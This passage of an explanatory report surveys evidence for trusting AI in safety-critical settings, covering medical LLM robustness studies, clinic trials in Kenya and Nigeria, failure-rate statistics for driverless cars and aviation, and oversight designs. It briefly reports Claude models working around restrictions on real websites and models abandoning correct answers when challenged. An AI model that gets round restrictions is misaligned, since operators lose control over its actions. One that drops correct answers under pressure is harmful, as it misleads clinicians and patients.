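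The models had just answered most of these questions correctly, so missing knowledge cannot explain the falls in accuracy. Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable, since doctors should also reconsider when they get new information. The researchers had told GPT-4.1 to write misleading texts that were medically accurate and did not contradict the right answer, but some texts may have made a wrong option look better than intended. When the follow-up gave no new information and only asked the model to check its assumptions, GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed, but Claude's fell to 69.6 per cent. In a hospital, a model like this could give the right diagnosis and then abandon it when a clinician disagreed.

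#### Shuffled options and irrelevant details

Some of the most alarming figures come from small models. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) rearranged the answer options in 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedGemma changed its answer 59 per cent of the time. Sometimes it chose the same letter even though that letter now marked a different answer. The version with 4 billion weights got only 47.6 per cent of the original questions right. A student who knew 30 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about the same, and would change 52 per cent of their answers if they guessed again after a random shuffle. Most of the instability is therefore what one would expect from a model that often does not know the answer.

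The same study found that the 27-billion-weight version had learned more than its written answers showed. When the researchers ignored those answers and took the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability, it got 64.5 per cent right, the best result in the study for either version.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a patient's race and sex to 150 MedQA questions. Six models changed their answers in 20.3 per cent of comparisons. The models included GPT-4o mini, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 8B, all small or old by late 2026. If a question did not start with the patient's age, the added sentence also gave it as 45, even when the patient was a newborn, so some of the changed answers may have been justified.

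The researchers also asked each model to find the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a particular wrong answer correct. For example, a 50-kilogram patient needs a first dose of 1,500 units of heparin (60 millilitres per kilogram × 50 kilograms × 0.5 units per millilitre). MedGemma correctly doubled the patient's weight to make 3,000 units the right dose. This is a good test of whether a model has learned a relation, because the model has to identify which fact the answer depends on. MedGemma answered 87 per cent of the original questions correctly and succeeded on 63 per cent of its attempts to change them. However, the researchers chose the wrong answers without checking that a small change could make them right, and they used other language models to mark the results.

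None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), a November study of six leading models, still describes language models as strong on specialist exam questions and weaker at complex medical reasoning. The altered exams show that the older models had learned a lot of medicine but applied it unreliably. They do not measure how often this unreliability would affect patients, because patients do not arrive with a written case and a list of possible answers.

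### Members of the public using a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford trial in which people had to describe the case to the model themselves. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read descriptions of medical situations to imagine themselves in, such as a sudden severe headache during an evening at the cinema. They had to name the conditions they might have and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

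The researchers assigned each participant at random to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly an internet search. They had published their plan for the trial in advance and collected the data between August and October 2024. They later added tests in which the models received the full case and answered without a participant:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
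|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group without a chatbot. All the groups chose the right action in roughly 43 per cent of cases.

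Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out important details. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later, sometimes in reply to the model's questions. Models also misinterpreted what participants wrote. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

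The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants left it out of their final answers in half of those. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

The models evidently had enough medical knowledge to identify the conditions. But a doctor also has to find out what the patient has not thought to mention and make the urgent possibility stand out, and the models did neither reliably. The users were only partly to blame, because even with the full case the models chose the wrong action almost half the time. That error matters more than misidentifying the condition if it keeps a patient with a brain haemorrhage at home.

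Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models sometimes scored over 80 per cent on exam questions about the same conditions when fewer than 20 per cent of participants got the case right. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but they did not find the same cases easy as people did. Real patients might do better or worse than the participants, who were healthy and were paid £2.25 each. Newer models might ask better questions, but only another trial with people could show whether they do.

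### Clinics in Kenya

Clinicians should be better than the public at describing a case and judging advice. In many Kenyan clinics, patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could help these officers. The trial ran from April to July 2025 with 103 officers and 9,691 patients in 16 clinics owned by the company Penda Health.

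The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. As an officer typed notes, the model checked them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors judged each case without knowing whether the patient had received assisted care.

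Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with assistance (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). The odds of failure, which are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, were therefore 8 per cent higher with assistance. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were 23 per cent lower with assistance (an odds ratio of 0.77).

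#### Why the two figures point in different directions

The likely reason is that assisted and unassisted patients went to different clinics. The trial randomised officers, not patients, and the numbers came out very uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients had assisted care and 401 did not, while at Pipeline the figures were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics with many assisted patients, whatever the officers did, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

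| Treatment failures | With assistance | Without assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics together | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

Assistance reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but appears to increase them when the clinics' figures are combined. The adjusted figure is more reliable because it compares patients within the same clinic, which removes this distortion.

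The result still does not show a benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.55 to 1.08. The tool might have cut the odds of failure by up to 45 per cent, raised them by up to 8 per cent or made no difference. That is between 13 fewer failures and one more for every 1,000 people treated. The raw figures do not show harm either, because they differ by only eight patients, which could easily be due to chance.

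The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 to 1 per cent. Under their assumptions about how much results vary between officers, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall to 1.5 per cent. The researchers point out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

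The trial cannot establish that the tool is safe. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital. Independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

#### Better notes and unused advice

The tool did improve the officers' notes. Experts reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan were each about 70 per cent higher with assistance. Experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases, but unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 per cent. Officers followed the advice fully only 20 per cent of the time and ignored it 23 per cent of the time. The experts thought 72 per cent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

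These figures suggest that GPT-4o had a reasonable grasp of common illnesses and that officers ignored much of its good advice. If they had followed its advice more often, they might have prevented more failures, but they would also have acted on more of the bad advice. Penda Health already audited its officers' work regularly, which may have left less room for improvement than in an ordinary clinic.

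### Clinics in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, found that better notes do not necessarily mean better care. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. The researchers could compare an assisted and an unassisted plan for the same patient, so differences between clinics could not distort the results the way they probably did in Kenya.

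Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. University doctors who later read some of the notes preferred the assisted plans. But doctors at the clinics, who had examined and treated the same patients, found little or no improvement in the diagnoses or treatments. Neither group of doctors knew which plans were assisted.

Laboratory tests provided a check independent of doctors' opinions. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested.

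The two groups of doctors probably disagreed because they had different information. The university doctors and the model both worked from the notes, so a plan could fit the notes and still be wrong for the patient. If a health worker had missed a symptom, neither the model nor a later reader could learn of it from the notes. The better-rated notes in Kenya may have had the same weakness, since the experts who rated them had not examined the patients.

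## What evidence would justify trusting a system with a safety-critical decision

The Kenyan trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The same problem arises with any safety-critical decision (one where an error can kill or seriously injure), because the worst errors may happen only once in millions of cases.

### Failure-free miles and hours

Suppose a system has the same small probability *p* of failing on every trial, whatever happened on the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5 per cent when *n* × *p* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about

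3 / *n*.

A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record.

| Claim | Failure-free use needed |
|---|---|
| At most one wrong decision in 1,000 | 3,000 decisions |
| At most one death per 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| At most one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, does this calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years, and longer if anyone died. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more common, so a few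 million miles can be enough to compare injury rates. This is why Waymo's record is stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths.

Kalra and Paddock asked whether a car is safe enough to be allowed into mass use. Strigini (2025) makes this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, in reply to the common objection that real fleets have far more than a hundred cars. Counting miles after thousands of cars are on the road answers a different question, and the public bears the risk in the meantime.

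In civil aviation, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. But no one can establish by testing that a system meets this requirement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

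Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if all we know about a system is that it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one and a one-in-ten chance of running for another 9,000.

### New conditions and new software

These calculations apply only while the system and its conditions of use stay the same. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles without a death, but only 300,000 of those miles are in snow. For driving in snow, the record rules out only death rates above one per 100,000 miles. If the cars then move to a city where a tenth of driving is in snow, the same record is compatible with an overall rate of one death per million miles, a hundred times the upper limit for the original conditions.

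A software update raises a similar problem, because the updated system has not driven any of the earlier miles. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one may be. Waymo's school bus fault, for example, came with a software update. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) warns that even small software changes can have unexpected results, and that frequent updates make it unclear when to test again.

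A company's record of safe updates doesn't guarantee that the next one will be safe. If someone knows only that *n* updates in a row were safe, and that each carries the same unknown risk, the chance that the next one is safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe updates, the next one still has a one-in-twelve chance of being bad.

### What knowledge of the design can replace

Engineers can claim more from the same amount of testing if they already have good reasons to expect a system to be safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much more in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose that, before any road test, engineers are 90 per cent sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues cautiously assume that if the engineers are wrong, the car is only slightly less safe than human drivers, because that shortfall would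 be the hardest to detect.

The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1. They must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence, so the test has to multiply them by about 2.1. The safer car would have a 99 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without causing a death, and the worse one a 47 per cent chance. Dividing 99 by 47 gives about 2.1, so 69 million miles without a death are enough, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the engineers were only 10 per cent sure at the start, the cars would need to drive 476 million miles without a death.

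The same method can be used to calculate how much more driving is needed after an update. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse than the old, the 69 million miles still count in full. If they are 99 per cent sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if they are 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied a related method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. In their example, where the engineers are 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

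All these savings depend on having good grounds for the initial confidence. For aircraft software, those grounds come from understanding how the program works. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers analyse what could go wrong, specify what the program must do and check the code against that specification. It reports that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its specification. When software has contributed to crashes, the requirements were wrong. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

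Engineers cannot check a neural network in this way, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers have to rely on testing the network from outside, which gives "very low confidence". Inspecting models from the inside may eventually justify more confidence, but so far Anthropic's tracing method has satisfactorily explained only a minority of answers. To justify 90 per cent confidence in a car, inspectors would have to show that its network contains no dangerous mechanism that could operate where the car is allowed to drive.

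For now, inspecting a system is better for finding reasons to distrust it, as happened with the COVID-19 X-ray networks, than for finding reasons to trust it. Confidence in a self-driving car may have to come from simpler parts of the system. Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety program that doesn't use machine learning and can stop the car.

### Abstaining when uncertain

A system can also pass its most uncertain cases to a person. Here is an invented example with 10,000 scans, sorted by the model's confidence in its own answer:

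| Model's confidence | Scans | Errors if the model decides | Errors if doctors decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 30 | 60 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Low | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |

If the model makes a decision on every scan, it makes 480 errors, an error rate of 4.8 per cent. If it abstains when its confidence is low, it decides on 90 per cent of the scans and gets 2 per cent of those wrong. If it also abstains at medium confidence, it decides on only 60 per cent and gets 0.5 per cent of those wrong.

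The model's error rate is lowest under the last policy, but the doctors' errors also harm patients. Each of the two policies leads to 280 errors by the model and doctors combined, and the more cautious one gives the doctors four times as many scans to read. Abstaining reduces harm only when the person who takes over would do better than the model on those cases.

Abstaining also relies on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which may stop being true when conditions change. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the model is highly confident about 500 of its images but gets 100 wrong. The error rate at high confidence then rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent, and no rule based on confidence would catch the extra errors. The weather model trained without examples of strong cyclones gave no sign that its forecast for Hurricane Lee was unreliable. A driverless car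 usually has to abstain by stopping, which can be dangerous on a fast road.

### Limits on use and independent checks

Restricting where and when a system operates reduces the range of situations it has to handle, so less evidence is needed to justify trusting it. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to running a nuclear reactor, which operators keep within safe limits by measuring a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without tracking everything in the core. The method works only if the system or its operators can tell when the system is near a limit.

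The system also has to respect the restrictions placed on it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. This shows that a system can be competent without behaving dependably.

A separate program can check each decision before it takes effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a design for cars with three parts: a "doer" that proposes an action, a "checker" that can block it, and a "fallback" that takes over when the checker blocks an action. The checker might verify only that the planned path stays clear of every detected object. This design suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as proving a theorem in Lean. If the doer fails to detect a pedestrian,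 a checker that relies on the same data will miss the pedestrian too, so the checker needs its own sensors.

Another approach is to have two separately developed systems judge each case, and to act only if they agree. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. One reason, given by Littlewood and Strigini, is that some cases are harder than others for every system. Suppose that 1 per cent of cases are hard, and that each system fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each still fails once in 1,000 cases, but both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent across all cases. Learned systems trained on the same data may have even more failures in common, as the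 weather models did.

### Human supervision

Many plans for medical AI assume that a clinician will notice when the AI is wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, and reported the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with notes highlighting important data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

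The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with the most accurate predictions and 96 to 120 per cent worse with the most misleading ones. A 100 per cent drop means that participants rated emergencies as no more concerning than other cases, and a larger drop means that they rated emergencies as less concerning.

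The participants had handled some of these cases easily without AI, so they did not lack the necessary knowledge. Adding notes that let participants check the predictions against the patient's data made no significant difference. Morey, Rayo and Woods think that the predictions changed how participants assessed the patients, and that participants were not simply leaving the decision to the AI.

Nearly all the participants were students, and they assessed patients from records rather than in person. The study also does not show how often a tool in real use would be this misleading. If every prediction were as good as the study's best or as bad as its worst, the tool would improve average performance as long as about two-thirds were good. But that average would include patients whose emergencies nurses would have recognised without help. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore recommend testing people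 and AI together, and reporting separately what happens when the AI does well, does badly and fails.

People can also trust a system too little, as the Kenyan clinical officers did when they ignored good advice. In driving, the supervisor's main problem is staying attentive through long periods when nothing goes wrong. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* notes that Uber's designers chose not to alert the safety driver when the vision system had difficulty identifying an object. They also included no way to detect a distracted driver, so having a human supervisor in the car provided little protection.

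### Staged approval in Utah

Regulators can let a system take over a decision gradually, as evidence about it builds up. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

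The state's agreement with the company runs for twelve months. It suspends certain rules but does not endorse the product. Patients whom the software physically harms can still seek legal remedies (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

The design has a clear advantage in the first stage, when the physician can count the software's mistakes before they reach a patient. But the number of cases is small. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and after 500 clean cases it could still be 0.6 per cent. An error that killed one patient in 500 would have a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 500 cases. A few hundred patients may be enough for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but would be far too few for heart drugs or insulin.

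The strength of the evidence also depends on how the physician reviews the prescriptions. The experiments with nurses suggest that someone who sees the software's choice first may be less likely to notice a mistake. If the physician chose a treatment before seeing the software's answer, agreement between them would be stronger evidence that the software was right. The weekly samples can detect a sudden increase in common errors, but they are poor at finding rare ones. If one prescription in 1,000 were wrong, a sample of 50 a week would include a wrong one once every 20 weeks on average.

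### Standards for aircraft and cars

US aviation regulators certify whole aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software separately, because a program's safety depends on what it controls. The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, relies on disciplined development and on checking the program against its requirements. It gives no guidance on predicting software's failure rate because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). A neural network fits this approach badly because its developers can check that they built and tested it carefully, but not that its weights implement a specification.

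Standards for road vehicles put more weight on the conditions of use and on experience. Developers define the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, and look for dangers that can arise in those conditions even when nothing is broken. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, and IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related systems, both encourage using evidence from operation. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that such standards do not specify how much old evidence should count after a change, so assessors tend to accept all of it or none.

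Bloomfield and Rushby would let developers use a component they cannot fully verify, provided other parts of the system make up for its weakness. The developers must then present an assurance case, which is an argument that the whole system is safe, with the evidence for each step and the doubts that remain. This is a reasonable way to handle a neural network, but the weakest safeguard limits the strength of the argument.

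### Advice on weapons

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) draws on the record of driverless cars for her advice on weapons. She considers generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, highly unsuitable for weapons systems because its behaviour is unpredictable and it lacks reliable reasoning, spatial awareness and the ability to check itself. In *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, slides for an engineering talk, she ruled it out for all safety-critical systems.

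She recommends strict rules for AI in weapons rather than a complete ban, because the same technology has so many civilian uses. She also wants the weapons tested on physical ranges, since road tests of driverless cars have revealed faults that simulation missed. The mathematical proofs and game results of autumn 2026 weaken her claim about reasoning but do not answer her point about predictability. A model that fails on nine problems in ten can still be useful to a mathematician, but not to someone firing a missile. An opponent will also look for situations in which the system fails, so it may fail much more often on a battlefield than on a test range.

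### The cost of refusing a safer system

Demanding too much evidence can also lead to deaths. About 32,700 people died on US roads in 2013. If driverless cars had done all the driving and been 20 per cent safer than people, about 6,500 fewer people would have died. But demonstrating that improvement would take about 5 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's method as Zhao and colleagues report it. A regulator who insisted on this proof before allowing wide use would probably never get it, because only wide use could produce that many miles. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 1993 that even a moderately reliable surgical robot could reduce the risk where surgeons often make mistakes.

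Strigini mentions another RAND report, which argued for adopting driverless cars early so that they would become much safer sooner. He notes that this transfers risk from future road users to present ones and depends on a forecast that the cars will improve. The case for early use is stronger when a system is already safer than the people it would replace. Even then, the public may not accept as high a death rate from machines as from people. Bloomfield and Rushby report one judgement that driverless cars should have to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. Demonstrating that with 95 per cent confidence would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

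Regulators can also limit a system to settings where there is good evidence that it is safe. When California barred Waymo from its freeways, it still let the company's cars drive on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is much stronger.
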